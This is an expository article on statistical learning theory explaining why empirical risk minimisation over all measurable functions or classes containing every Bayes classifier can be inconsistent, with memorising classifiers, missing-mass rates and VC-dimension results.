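# Why empirical risk minimisation fails over very large function classes, and how restricting the class restores learnability

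## Learning from a sample: risk, empirical risk and consistency

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for learning from examples. To predict whether an email is spam, for instance, one collects labelled emails, fixes a set of candidate functions from inputs to labels, and picks a candidate that makes the fewest errors on the collected emails. Much of machine learning follows this method or approximates it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when such methods work, grew out of the question of whether a function that makes few errors on the collected examples will also make few errors on new ones.

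ERM comes with guarantees when the set of candidate functions is suitably restricted. If the set contains every function, ERM can return one that reproduces the labels in the sample but does no better than guessing on all other inputs, and more data may not help.

### The setting

Binary classification, with only two possible labels, is the simplest case. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever passes through a narrow stretch of river, and a program that must decide which pictures show a seabass. Each picture gives an input x, a pair of numbers for the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture. The label y is 1 for a seabass and 0 for anything else. A classifier f assigns a label to every possible input, and the training sample consists of n labelled pictures (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ).

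The theory assumes that inputs and labels follow a joint probability distribution P, and that every example, in the sample or later, is drawn independently from P. The learner does not know P, which may be any distribution. Classical statistics usually starts from a particular family of distributions and estimates its parameters. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) draw this contrast and give drug discovery as a case where independence fails badly. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test only compounds they have already picked out as promising, and the labelled compounds are not a random draw from any population of compounds.

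The input need not settle the label. Two pictures with the same size and brightness may show a seabass and a plastic bag, and the people who label pictures make mistakes. A single quantity covers both sources of uncertainty, the conditional label probability

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

The 0-1 loss is 1 when a classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on a new example, which for 0-1 loss is its probability of error, R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

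At an input x, the answer 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the answer 0 with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier therefore minimises the probability of error by answering 1 when η(x) is at least one half and 0 otherwise. Its risk, the Bayes risk, is the average over inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and no classifier has a lower risk. The Bayes risk can be far from zero. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then someone guessing gender from height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of the people of that height, however much data they have seen.

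Anyone who knew P could write down the Bayes classifier and stop there. The learner has only the sample, and can compute only the empirical risk of f, its average loss on the sample:

Rₙ(f) = (number of examples i with f(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ) / n.

ERM takes a class F of classifiers, which the learner fixes before seeing the data, and returns a member of F with the lowest empirical risk. A minimiser always exists, because Rₙ can take only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Usually there are many minimisers. If a straight line separates the seabass from everything else in the sample, so does any line tilted slightly enough from it, and these lines classify some future pictures differently.

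When several classifiers minimise the empirical risk, the definition of ERM does not specify which to return. Sterkenburg therefore remarks that ERM is not quite an algorithm. It is a family of rules, one for each way of breaking ties. Sterkenburg reasonably sets the matter aside, since the guarantees in that paper hold for every minimiser. Ties matter much more when the class is so rich that one sample has both excellent minimisers and terrible ones, such as a classifier that merely memorises the sample. A positive result about ERM should therefore cover every way of breaking ties, while a negative result may show only that some way of breaking them fails.

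### What counts as success

Write fₙ for the function that a learning rule returns from n examples, R_F for the lowest risk in the class F, and R_B for the Bayes risk. (If no function in F attains the lowest value, R_F is the limit that the risks in F approach from above.) A rule is consistent relative to F, under a distribution P, if for every ε > 0

P(R(fₙ) − R_F > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

The outer probability is over the draw of the sample. An unlucky sample can mislead any rule, so we can require only that such samples become rare as the sample size grows. A rule is Bayes-consistent if the same statement holds with R_B in place of R_F.

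A rule can be consistent relative to F without being Bayes-consistent. Let F contain a single function, which answers "no seabass" to every picture. A rule that returns this function is trivially consistent relative to F, because the function is the best in a class of one. The rule is Bayes-consistent only if no classifier outside F does better, and one will if the camera takes reasonably clear pictures.

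Both definitions concern a single distribution P. Since the learner does not know P, the more useful property is universal consistency, which requires convergence under every distribution. Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, uses "consistent" only for universal convergence to the Bayes risk, and requires convergence of the expected risk rather than convergence in probability. These two kinds of convergence are equivalent here because the risk lies between 0 and 1 and the Bayes risk is its lowest possible value.

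Universal consistency still allows the speed of convergence to depend on P. A rule might need a hundred examples under one distribution and a billion under another, with no ceiling over all of them, and the learner would have no way of telling which case applied. Distribution-free learnability rules this out. A class F has this property if there are a learning rule and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution P and every n ≥ m(ε, δ),

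R(fₙ) ≤ R_F + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The literature calls such a class PAC learnable, for "probably approximately correct", where δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". PAC learnability differs from universal consistency relative to F in the order of the quantifiers. The sample size is fixed before the distribution and must be large enough for every distribution, so the learner can calculate it before collecting any data.

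When the target is the Bayes risk, a rule can be consistent for every distribution without having a guaranteed rate of convergence. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that a universally Bayes-consistent rule exists. It labels a new input by majority vote among the k nearest training inputs, where k grows without bound as the sample size n grows, but k/n tends to zero. A theorem in Cesa-Bianchi's notes shows that neither this rule nor any other has a guaranteed rate. The theorem applies to any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, … that starts below a certain constant and decreases to zero, however slowly. For every such sequence and every learning rule, there is a distribution with Bayes risk zero under which the rule's expected risk is at least aₙ for every n. By contrast, when ERM is run over a finite class, its excess risk relative to the best function in that class shrinks in proportion to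 1/√n, whatever the distribution.

A simple identity connects the two targets:

R(fₙ) − R_B = (R(fₙ) − R_F) + (R_F − R_B).

The first term on the right is the estimation error, which arises because we pick a function from F using only a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, which arises because we search only in F. Suppose the best possible seabass classifier errs on 10% of pictures, the best straight line on 15%, and the line that ERM returns on 18%. The excess of 8 percentage points then consists of 3 points of estimation error and 5 of approximation error. More pictures can reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error, which does not depend on the sample.

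Enlarging F can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error, because a richer class contains more functions that fit the sample well by chance. Statisticians also call the estimation error variance and the approximation error bias, terms that come from regression with squared error. If F contains every function, the approximation error is zero under every distribution, so ERM would be universally Bayes-consistent if the estimation error also went to zero.

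### A function fixed in advance

The case for trusting empirical risk starts with the law of large numbers. If we choose a classifier f before drawing the sample, its losses on the n examples are independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability R(f) and to 0 otherwise. Their average, Rₙ(f), therefore converges to R(f) as n grows.

Hoeffding's inequality adds a figure for finite samples. For every n and every ε > 0,

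P(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 examples and a gap of 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the right-hand side is about 0.013. A classifier with a true error rate of 20% is therefore unlikely to err on only 12% of a thousand random pictures. The bound is usable in practice because it does not involve P or R(f), which the learner does not know. Halving ε while keeping the same confidence takes four times as many examples.

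In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech, Abu-Mostafa (2012) says that Hoeffding's inequality justifies verifying a function, as opposed to learning one. A held-out test set relies on the same reasoning. The classifier is fixed before the fresh examples come in, so the inequality applies to its error rate on those examples, however an engineer arrived at it.

### A function chosen from the data

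The argument fails for ERM because ERM uses the same examples to choose the function and to score it. For each fixed f, Hoeffding's inequality shows that misleading samples, those on which Rₙ(f) is far from R(f), are improbable. But different functions have different misleading samples. A sample that gives an accurate estimate of one function's risk may underestimate another's, and ERM tends to choose functions whose risk is underestimated.

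Abu-Mostafa illustrates the effect with coins. One fair coin, tossed ten times, shows ten heads with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, and the probability that at least one of them shows ten heads is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62.

If a fair coin lands heads ten times in ten tosses, the observed frequency differs from the probability by 0.5. For n = 10 and ε = 0.5, Hoeffding's bound is 2 exp(−5), or about 0.013. The probability of so large a gap is well below this bound for any coin chosen before the tosses, but more than forty times the bound for the coin chosen afterwards because it had the most heads. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only when the choice of coin does not depend on the tosses.

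To turn the coins into classifiers, let each input be a string of 1,001 bits. The first bit agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the other thousand are fair coin tosses unrelated to the label or to one another. The class F has 1,001 members, the jth of which predicts that the label equals the jth bit. The first function has risk 0.2 and the others have risk 0.5. On a sample of ten examples, the thousand useless functions behave exactly like the thousand coins, so with probability 0.62 at least one of them makes no error. The good function makes at least one error with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 0.89. These events are independent, so both occur with probability about 0.56. When they do, every minimiser is a useless function, and ERM selects one however it breaks ties.

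In this example, more data solves the problem. With 400 examples, the chance that any of the useless functions does as well as the good one is below one in ten thousand. The thousand functions stay the same as the sample grows, so the poor performance of each useless one eventually shows. An infinite class, however, may contain, for every sample however large, some function that fits it perfectly by accident. The risk also depends on how much the functions differ, not just on how many there are. If a thousand functions nearly always agreed, their errors would rise and fall together on any sample, and choosing among them would be hardly riskier than fixing one in advance.

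### Where the question arose

A result that holds for each function need not hold for the function chosen from the sample, but some researchers overlooked this in print. In *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, Chervonenkis (2015) credits W. H. Highleyman with first treating learning as the minimisation of empirical risk, in 1962. Highleyman argued that since empirical risk converges to risk for any decision rule, minimising one must in the long run be equivalent to minimising the other, a justification Chervonenkis calls "wild". Ya. I. Khurgin and a doctoral student then derived sample sizes with no restriction on the rules, such as about 300 observations for an accuracy of 10%. Chervonenkis and Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked on pattern recognition at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow since the early 1960s, had to review that paper, and a heated argument followed in the summer of 1965.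 Chervonenkis objected that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but that the odds are different at a venereal clinic, and that looking for the best decision rule is like going to the clinic. Khurgin complained that the two were demanding uniform convergence, and they agreed. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between empirical risk and risk over the whole class tends to zero.

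By Chervonenkis's account, they believed at that point that ERM was consistent for linear rules but could not prove it without assuming a discrete input space. They had draft proofs in July 1966 and published a three-page announcement in 1968, which Bottou (2013) regards in *In hindsight* as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. The full proofs appeared in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), which opens with the contrast that had divided the reviewers from Khurgin. Bernoulli's theorem, the original law of large numbers, concerns the frequency of one event, whereas many applications require judging a whole class of events from a single sample. For a classifier, the event is an error, and its frequency in the sample is the empirical risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis add that uniform convergence over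 such a class can fail even in the simplest examples.

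## Minimising training error over all measurable functions

Uniform convergence fails when the class F contains every measurable function, meaning every function regular enough for its risk to be defined. This includes any classifier a programmer could write down. With this class the approximation error is zero, but von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which ERM can return a useless function, however large the sample.

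### A classifier that stores the sample

In the example, inputs are uniform on the interval [0, 1]. The labels are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes nothing of substance, and the input settles the label: Y = +1 if X ≥ 0.5, and Y = −1 otherwise. From a sample of n examples, define the classifier

fₙ(x) = Yᵢ if x = Xᵢ for some i, and fₙ(x) = +1 otherwise.

The classifier fₙ returns an input's stored label if the input is in the sample, and +1 otherwise.

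The empirical risk of fₙ is 0, the lowest possible value, so fₙ is a minimiser. Its risk, however, is 1/2, however large n is. A new uniform input has probability zero of matching any of the n training inputs, so with probability one fₙ predicts +1, which is right in the upper half of the interval and wrong in the lower half. The Bayes risk is 0, because the function that switches from −1 to +1 at 0.5 never errs. That function also has empirical risk 0, so ERM does not favour it over fₙ.

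Even a familiar class of functions, the polynomials, can produce the memorising classifier. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use this classifier to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and then set an exercise showing that a polynomial can do the memorising. The polynomial is minus the product of the squared distances from x to each tasty papaya in the sample. It is zero at those papayas and negative everywhere else, so the rule "tasty if the polynomial is at least zero" memorises the sample and labels everything new "not tasty". The polynomial's degree is twice the number of tasty papayas in the sample, so a learner who allows polynomials of every degree also allows the memorising classifiers.

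### What a minimiser can do outside the sample

The same argument works on input spaces other than the interval and with default answers other than +1, as long as the distribution of inputs is atomless, meaning that every single input has probability zero. For any measurable classifier g, with probability one over the draw of the sample, some minimiser over all measurable functions has empirical risk 0, agrees with g everywhere outside the sample, and has risk exactly R(g).

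The proof uses the fact that the n training inputs are all different with probability one, since any two are equal with probability zero and there are only finitely many pairs. We can therefore define gₙ(x) = Yᵢ if x = Xᵢ, and gₙ(x) = g(x) otherwise, without conflicting labels. The function gₙ is measurable because it differs from g on at most a finite set, and its empirical risk is 0. A new input falls in that set with probability zero, so R(gₙ) = R(g).

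The proof uses the premise twice. If inputs could repeat, the same input might occur with both labels, and then no function would fit the sample perfectly. If the sampled inputs had positive probability, storing their labels would improve the predictions.

The risks of the minimisers take every value from the Bayes risk R_B to 1 − R_B. For any classifier g, let −g be the classifier that always gives the opposite answer. Exactly one of the two is wrong on each example, so R(−g) = 1 − R(g). Since no classifier has risk below R_B, none has risk above 1 − R_B. Taking g to be the Bayes classifier gives a minimiser with risk R_B, and taking g to be its opposite gives one with risk 1 − R_B. To get the values in between when inputs lie in [0, 1], for example, g can follow the opposite of the Bayes classifier up to a point t and the Bayes classifier after it. As t moves from 0 to 1, the risk of g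 rises continuously from R_B to 1 − R_B.

With noiseless labels, the functions that minimise training error have risks ranging from 0 to 1. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, describe the function with risk 1 as having "minimum empirical risk but maximum risk". They also say that, for any sample, some function has a gap of 1 between its risk and its empirical risk. This is true only for noiseless labels, because the function must predict the wrong label everywhere outside the sample, which no function can do when labels are noisy. In general the largest gap is 1 − R_B, where R_B is the Bayes risk. Since R_B is never more than 1/2, this gap is at least 1/2 however large the sample, so uniform convergence fails.

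When labels are noisy, ERM over all measurable functions can exclude the best classifier. Suppose that inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and that every label is +1 with probability 0.9, whatever the input. The Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and has risk 0.1. It fits a sample of 100 examples perfectly only if all 100 labels are +1, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Otherwise it is not a minimiser, because a classifier that stores the sample and predicts a default label elsewhere has zero training error. If the default is +1, this classifier differs from the Bayes classifier only at the training inputs labelled −1, and its risk is also 0.1. If the default is −1, its risk is 0.9. Copying the label of the nearest training input also gives zero training error, with risk of about 0.18. ERM can return any of these three classifiers, since it compares only their training errors.

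Low training error therefore does not select a good function from this class, although some minimisers are as good as any classifier can be. In the lecture notes *Statistical Regularization and Learning Theory*, Nowak and Willett (2004) write that a function that matches the sample and takes "any value" elsewhere "could be a very poor predictor".

### Breaking ties

If a learner fixes the default g in advance, the resulting rule has risk R(g) whatever the sample. A learner could instead let the default depend on the sample, storing the training labels and using Stone's nearest-neighbour vote for every other input. This rule would both minimise the empirical risk and be Bayes-consistent, but its consistency would come entirely from the vote. Requiring low empirical risk constrains the rule only at the n training points, which have total probability zero.

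Whether ERM over all measurable functions fails therefore depends on whether every way of breaking ties must succeed or only one. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, judge ERM by the worst function that fits the sample, so they count a class as learnable by ERM only if every way succeeds. By that standard, ERM over all measurable functions fails under every distribution with atomless inputs, unless the Bayes risk is 1/2 and there is nothing to learn. It does not fail if only one way of breaking ties has to succeed.

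One of Hanneke and Xu's examples shows that ERM can succeed over a class that can memorise its training data. Let F contain every classifier that outputs +1 on some finite set of inputs and −1 on all others. This class can memorise any sample in which no input repeats, by outputting +1 on exactly the training inputs with label +1. Uniform convergence fails for F under every atomless distribution, as van Handel (2010) points out in *The Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Property*, because the set of training inputs has frequency 1 in the sample but probability 0. But when inputs are uniform on [0, 1], ERM always achieves the lowest risk in F, because any two members differ only on a finite set and so have the same risk.

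Suppose we enlarge F by one function, which always outputs +1, and every label is +1. The new function has risk 0, but the function that outputs +1 on the training inputs and −1 elsewhere fits the sample equally well and has risk 1. Hanneke and Xu conclude that no ERM algorithm can learn the enlarged class. This holds only under their convention of judging ERM by its worst minimiser, since a learner that returned the constant function whenever it fits the sample would make no errors here.

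von Luxburg and Schölkopf write that if a class contains functions that merely memorise the data, "then the ERM principle cannot work". The class of finite sets is a counterexample if "work" means consistency relative to the class. For ERM to be in danger, the class must contain memorising functions together with something much better, and the class of all measurable functions contains both whenever inputs are atomless and the labels are at all predictable.

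### Countable domains

ERM over all functions behaves differently when there are only countably many possible inputs, such as the natural numbers or all finite strings of text. Every distribution on such a domain has atoms, which are inputs of positive probability. Under each distribution, every minimiser is then Bayes-consistent, however it breaks ties and however noisy the labels are.

The proof compares the true distribution of labelled inputs with the empirical distribution, which gives each labelled input its frequency in the sample. For a set E of labelled inputs, let p(E) be its probability and pₙ(E) its frequency, and let Dₙ be the largest value of |pₙ(E) − p(E)| over all sets E. The errors of a classifier f form one such set, with probability R(f) and frequency Rₙ(f). The gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore at most Dₙ for every classifier at once. If fₙ is any minimiser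 and f_B is the Bayes classifier, then

R(fₙ) − R_B = [R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)] + [Rₙ(fₙ) − Rₙ(f_B)] + [Rₙ(f_B) − R(f_B)].

The first and third brackets are each at most Dₙ. The second is at most 0 because fₙ minimises the empirical risk over a class that contains f_B. The excess risk is therefore at most 2Dₙ.

We still have to show that Dₙ tends to zero. For any ε > 0, some finite set of labelled inputs has total probability at least 1 − ε. By the law of large numbers, the frequencies of these inputs eventually match their probabilities to within a total error of ε. The remaining labelled inputs together have probability at most ε, and eventually have frequency at most 2ε. Eventually, therefore, pₙ(E) and p(E) differ by at most 3ε for every set E. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) gives explicit bounds on the speed of this convergence.

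The argument fails at this last step when the inputs are atomless. If E is the set of examples in the sample, then pₙ(E) = 1 and p(E) = 0, so Dₙ = 1 for every n. For this reason, Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation*, call the empirical distribution a bad estimate of an atomless distribution when Dₙ is the measure of error.

A minimiser over all functions on a countable domain still memorises the sample. It gives the majority label at each input in the sample and an arbitrary label at every other input. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this algorithm Memorize, and note that it is the same "bad learner" that fails on the papayas. Its success here, they write, "raises doubt about the usefulness of consistency guarantees". The doubt is reasonable, because Memorize never uses the label of one input to predict the label of another. It succeeds because the probability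 of drawing an unseen input shrinks as the sample grows, though this can happen very slowly.

How fast the memorising classifier's risk falls depends on the distribution, and no single rate holds for all of them. Suppose every label is +1 and the classifier predicts −1 on inputs it has not seen. Its risk is then exactly the missing mass, the total probability of the inputs that do not occur in the sample. Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove in *The Missing Mass Problem* that for any sequence r₁ > r₂ > … that starts below 1 and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on the natural numbers whose expected missing mass exceeds rₙ for every n. With this way of breaking ties, the expected risk can therefore fall more slowly than any given rate.

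Changing the default does not give a common rate either. By the version of the No-Free-Lunch theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give for a countably infinite domain, for any learning algorithm and any sample size there is a distribution with noiseless labels under which the algorithm is likely to return a classifier with a large error. They explain that this does not contradict the consistency of Memorize, because in the theorem the distribution is chosen after the sample size, whereas in consistency it is chosen before.

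Bousquet and colleagues say in a footnote that a minimiser may be unable to reach risk 1 if the distribution has atoms, but add that "a similar phenomenon occurs" as long as infinitely many inputs are possible. This is right at any given sample size, because some of the probability always remains unseen and a minimiser can be wrong on all of it. It would be wrong as a claim about a fixed distribution on a countable domain, where this error tends to zero as the sample grows.

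### How much data memorising needs

A finite domain does allow a common rate, and the numbers show how memorising works when it works. Take 1,000 equally likely inputs with noiseless labels, and a default that is wrong at every input outside the sample. The risk is again the missing mass. A given input is absent from a sample of n examples with probability (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, so the expected risk is

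(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

| Examples | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

A sample of 1,000 examples covers only about 63% of the inputs because some inputs repeat. A sample of 5,000 covers nearly all of them, so even the worst default for unseen inputs rarely affects a prediction.

The expected missing mass can shrink more slowly when inputs have unequal probabilities. It is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all inputs, where p is the probability of the input. A very common input contributes little because it is almost certainly in the sample, and a very rare one because its probability is small. The term is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), and Berend and Kontorovich deduce that the expected missing mass on a domain of k inputs is at most k/(en) once n exceeds k, where e ≈ 2.718. For k = 1,000 and n = 5,000, the bound is about 0.074, more than ten times the figure for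 equally likely inputs. A distribution with one input of probability 0.8 and 999 rare ones that share the rest equally nearly reaches this bound.

Noisy labels require more data, since the learner has to see an input several times before the majority label becomes reliable. With k inputs and two labels, there are 2k possible input-label pairs. Berend and Kontorovich's bounds on the empirical distribution imply that, after n examples, the expected excess risk of any minimiser is at most √(2k/n). For 1,000 inputs, this guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.1 after 200,000 examples, under every distribution and with every way of breaking ties. If the labels are noiseless, the bound on the missing mass gives the same guarantee after about 3,700 examples.

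Every input that a computer stores comes from a finite domain, so its distribution is never atomless, and minimising training error is consistent once the sample is large enough. But the number of examples that memorising needs grows with the number of inputs, and is often too large for anyone to collect. For example, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,001 bits. If at least a thousand of the bits are independent fair coin tosses, no string has probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a billion examples cover less than 10⁻²⁹¹ of the total probability. The minimisers then have practically the same range of risks as under an atomless distribution.

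A learner can use the sample to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that a new input does not appear in the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it by the fraction of examples whose input occurs exactly once. For a sample of n examples, the expected value of this estimate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/n. If almost every input in a large sample occurs only once, nearly all of the probability lies on unseen inputs, and a perfect fit to the sample gives almost no information about a function's risk.

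### Distributions with atoms and an atomless part

Many distributions mix the two kinds. Daily rainfall, if measured exactly, is an example. A dry day gives the value zero, which has positive probability, while the amount on a wet day varies continuously, so no particular amount has positive probability. Suppose we want to predict from one day's rainfall whether it will rain the next day, and our sample consists of pairs of consecutive days drawn independently from a very long record.

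The set A of atoms of any distribution is countable, because at most ten inputs can have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. A classifier's risk is its probability of erring on an input in A plus its probability of erring on an input outside A. The values of a measurable function can be set separately at each input, so a minimiser over all measurable functions must make as few errors as possible on the training examples that fall in A. The argument for countable domains then applies to that part of the risk, so the excess there tends to zero for every minimiser. Outside A, the argument for atomless inputs applies, so a minimiser can agree with any measurable function.

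Suppose that 60% of days are dry, that rain follows a dry day with probability 0.2, and that rain follows a wet day with probability 0.7, however much rain fell. The Bayes classifier predicts a dry day after a dry one and rain after a wet one. Each kind of day contributes 0.12 to its risk (0.6 × 0.2 for dry days and 0.4 × 0.3 for wet ones), for a total of 0.24. As the sample grows, every minimiser comes to predict a dry day after a dry one, because that one input keeps recurring. After wet days, a minimiser may still predict "dry" for every amount not in the sample, which contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to its risk. The risk of the worst minimiser therefore tends to 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40, and all of the excess over the Bayes risk comes from wet days.

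## Classes that contain the best classifier for every distribution

A class F has zero approximation error under every distribution if it contains, for each distribution, a classifier whose risk equals the Bayes risk. Such a class need not contain every measurable function. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf claim that ERM fails over any such class, writing that making F large enough to contain the Bayes classifiers of all distributions "will lead to inconsistency". However, their example of the memorising classifier assumes that F contains all functions, and they give no separate proof for smaller classes.

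The claim needs its own proof because a distribution does not fully determine its Bayes classifier. A classifier's risk stays the same if we change its answers on a set of inputs with probability zero, or on inputs where both labels are equally likely. As *A new analytical approach to consistency and overfitting* (2016) points out, the Bayes classifier is unique only if the inputs with η(x) = 1/2 have total probability zero. Even then, it is unique only if we treat classifiers that differ with probability zero as the same.

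F can therefore omit many functions, including every memorising classifier in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example. Those classifiers output +1 everywhere outside the sample. If we remove every classifier that outputs +1 at all but finitely many inputs from the measurable classifiers on [0, 1], the remaining class still contains a Bayes classifier for every distribution. A distribution has at most countably many atoms, so there is an infinite sequence of distinct inputs that each have probability zero. If we removed the distribution's Bayes classifier, we can switch its output to −1 along this sequence without changing its risk. The new classifier is in the remaining class because it outputs −1 at infinitely many inputs.

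### Finite sets with arbitrary labels

We can show that F is large using only distributions on finitely many inputs. Given any m distinct inputs with any labels, let P give each labelled input probability 1/m. The Bayes risk is zero, and each error adds 1/m to the risk, so a Bayes classifier must label all m inputs correctly. Since F contains a Bayes classifier for P, it contains a function that realises this labelling. The inputs and labels were arbitrary, so F realises all 2ᵐ labellings of any m inputs, which means that F shatters every finite set.

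On an infinite domain, F therefore has infinite VC dimension, meaning that it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that no learning rule, including ERM, then has a nontrivial guarantee that holds for all distributions at once. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which has a machine-checked proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026).

ERM can succeed over a class that shatters every finite set, so shattering alone does not show that ERM is inconsistent under a particular distribution. Two classes already discussed are examples: all functions on the natural numbers, under every distribution, and the classifiers on [0, 1] that output +1 only on a finite set, when inputs are uniform. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state as a theorem that ERM is consistent relative to a class if and only if the class has finite VC dimension, which would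 prove their claim immediately. The class of all functions on the natural numbers is a counterexample if the speed of convergence may depend on the distribution, but the theorem holds for guarantees that cover all distributions at once.

Infinite VC dimension also rules out any guaranteed rate for ERM, even one whose constants may depend on the distribution. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) proves that for any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, some distribution and some way of breaking ties keep the expected excess risk above that rate, up to constants, at infinitely many sample sizes. The paper calls the rates for these classes "at least arbitrarily slow", which covers both slow convergence and no convergence. In their earlier paper, Hanneke and Xu leave open whether a simple criterion identifies the classes that every ERM rule can learn. Showing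 that ERM never converges over a class containing all Bayes classifiers requires distributions with infinitely many inputs.

### Mixing the input distribution with the sample

Let P be a distribution whose input distribution μ is atomless. Let x₁, …, xₙ be a sample of n distinct inputs with observed labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let g be any measurable classifier. To draw an example from a second distribution Q, we toss a fair coin. On heads, we draw an input x from μ and label it g(x). On tails, we pick one of the n training examples at random and keep its observed label.

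No data come from Q. Its only purpose is to find a function in F, which contains a Bayes classifier for every distribution and therefore for Q. Write μ(f ≠ g) for the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn from μ. The risk of any classifier f under Q is

R_Q(f) = ½ μ(f ≠ g) + ½ Rₙ(f),

because on heads f errs when it disagrees with g, and on tails it errs as often as it does on the training sample.

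The classifier that stores the training labels and follows g everywhere else attains the lowest possible value of R_Q, which is zero, because μ gives the n training inputs probability zero. F may not contain that classifier, but it contains some f with R_Q(f) = 0. Both terms on the right must then be zero. It follows that f minimises the empirical risk over F, because Rₙ(f) = 0, and has the same risk under P as g, because μ(f ≠ g) = 0.

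Thus, for almost every sample and every g, F contains an empirical risk minimiser with the same risk as g, just as the class of all measurable functions does. If g always predicts the opposite label to the Bayes classifier for P, this minimiser has risk 1 − R_B, however large n is. The lowest risk in F is R_B, so the minimiser's excess risk is 1 − 2R_B.

So for every distribution with atomless inputs and Bayes risk below 1/2, some way of breaking ties makes ERM inconsistent over F. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's claim is correct in this sense, but it does not hold for every way of breaking ties, because setting g equal to the Bayes classifier gives a minimiser with risk R_B.

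The argument still works for the reduced class on [0, 1], although the function it used before is missing. In the example with uniform inputs and labels that switch from −1 to +1 at 0.5, the class no longer contains the classifier that stores the sample and outputs +1 elsewhere. It does contain a function that stores the sample and, elsewhere, outputs −1 at rational numbers and +1 at irrational numbers. This function also has zero training error, and its risk is also 1/2 because a uniform input is rational with probability zero.

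The construction needs one change when the distribution has some atoms, because the same input can then occur in the sample with both labels. On tails, we pick one of the distinct training inputs and give it its majority label. On heads, we draw an input from μ conditioned on lying outside the sample. F then contains a function that gives every training input its majority label and agrees with g elsewhere, except with probability zero. In the rainfall example, any class that contains all Bayes classifiers therefore also contains minimisers as bad as the worst ones over all measurable functions.

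### From bad minimisers to a bad rule

The mixture argument gives a bad minimiser for each sample separately, but a learning rule must choose a function for every possible sample. Hanneke and Xu, like many authors, require this choice to depend measurably on the sample, so that statements about the rule's output have well-defined probabilities. For an arbitrary F, the argument does not guarantee that the bad minimisers can be chosen measurably.

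This gap has little effect on the conclusion. Every bad minimiser has risk exactly 1 − R_B, so whichever one we choose, the risk of the output is constant with probability one, and the claim that it does not converge to R_B is well defined. Even if we accept only measurable rules, we can conclude that the risk of the worst minimiser does not improve with more data.

The bad rule also depends on P, since g is the opposite of P's own Bayes classifier. But over all measurable functions, a single rule fails under every distribution with atomless inputs and Bayes risk below 1/2. It returns the stored label at each training input and the opposite of Stone's nearest-neighbour vote at every other input. The vote's risk tends to R_B, so this rule's risk tends to 1 − R_B.

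In *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, Mücke and Steinwart (2019) construct such a rule for much more restricted classes, using squared error. They divide a cube of inputs into small cells and predict the average training label in each cell. They then correct the prediction at each training input, either on a tiny cube around it or at that point alone, so that the function fits the data as well as any function can. If the cells shrink at a suitable rate as the sample grows, this rule converges to the regression function, which gives the average label at each input. They get a bad rule from the same class by reversing the sign of the cell averages and recomputing the corrections. This rule fits the data equally well but converges to the negative of the regression function, except at inputs with positive probability, where it converges to the regression function itself.

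Suppose the input distribution is atomless and every label is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, so the regression function is 0.8 everywhere. The expected squared error tends to 0.36 for the good rule and 2.92 for the bad rule, whereas always predicting zero gives an error of 1. When the regression function is smooth, Mücke and Steinwart's bound on the speed of convergence is the same for both rules, even though the bad rule converges to the wrong limit.

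### Classes that only approximate the Bayes classifiers

Many classes come arbitrarily close to every Bayes classifier without containing all of them. One example is the class of polynomial classifiers on [0, 1], which output the sign of a polynomial of any degree. Suppose inputs are uniform and the correct label is +1 on (1/2, 1], −1 on (1/4, 1/2], +1 on (1/8, 1/4], and so on, alternating forever. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so no polynomial classifier has risk zero. But a polynomial of degree d can match the labels on the first d + 1 intervals. The remaining intervals have total length 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, so the risk is at most 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, which is below 0.001 when d = 9.

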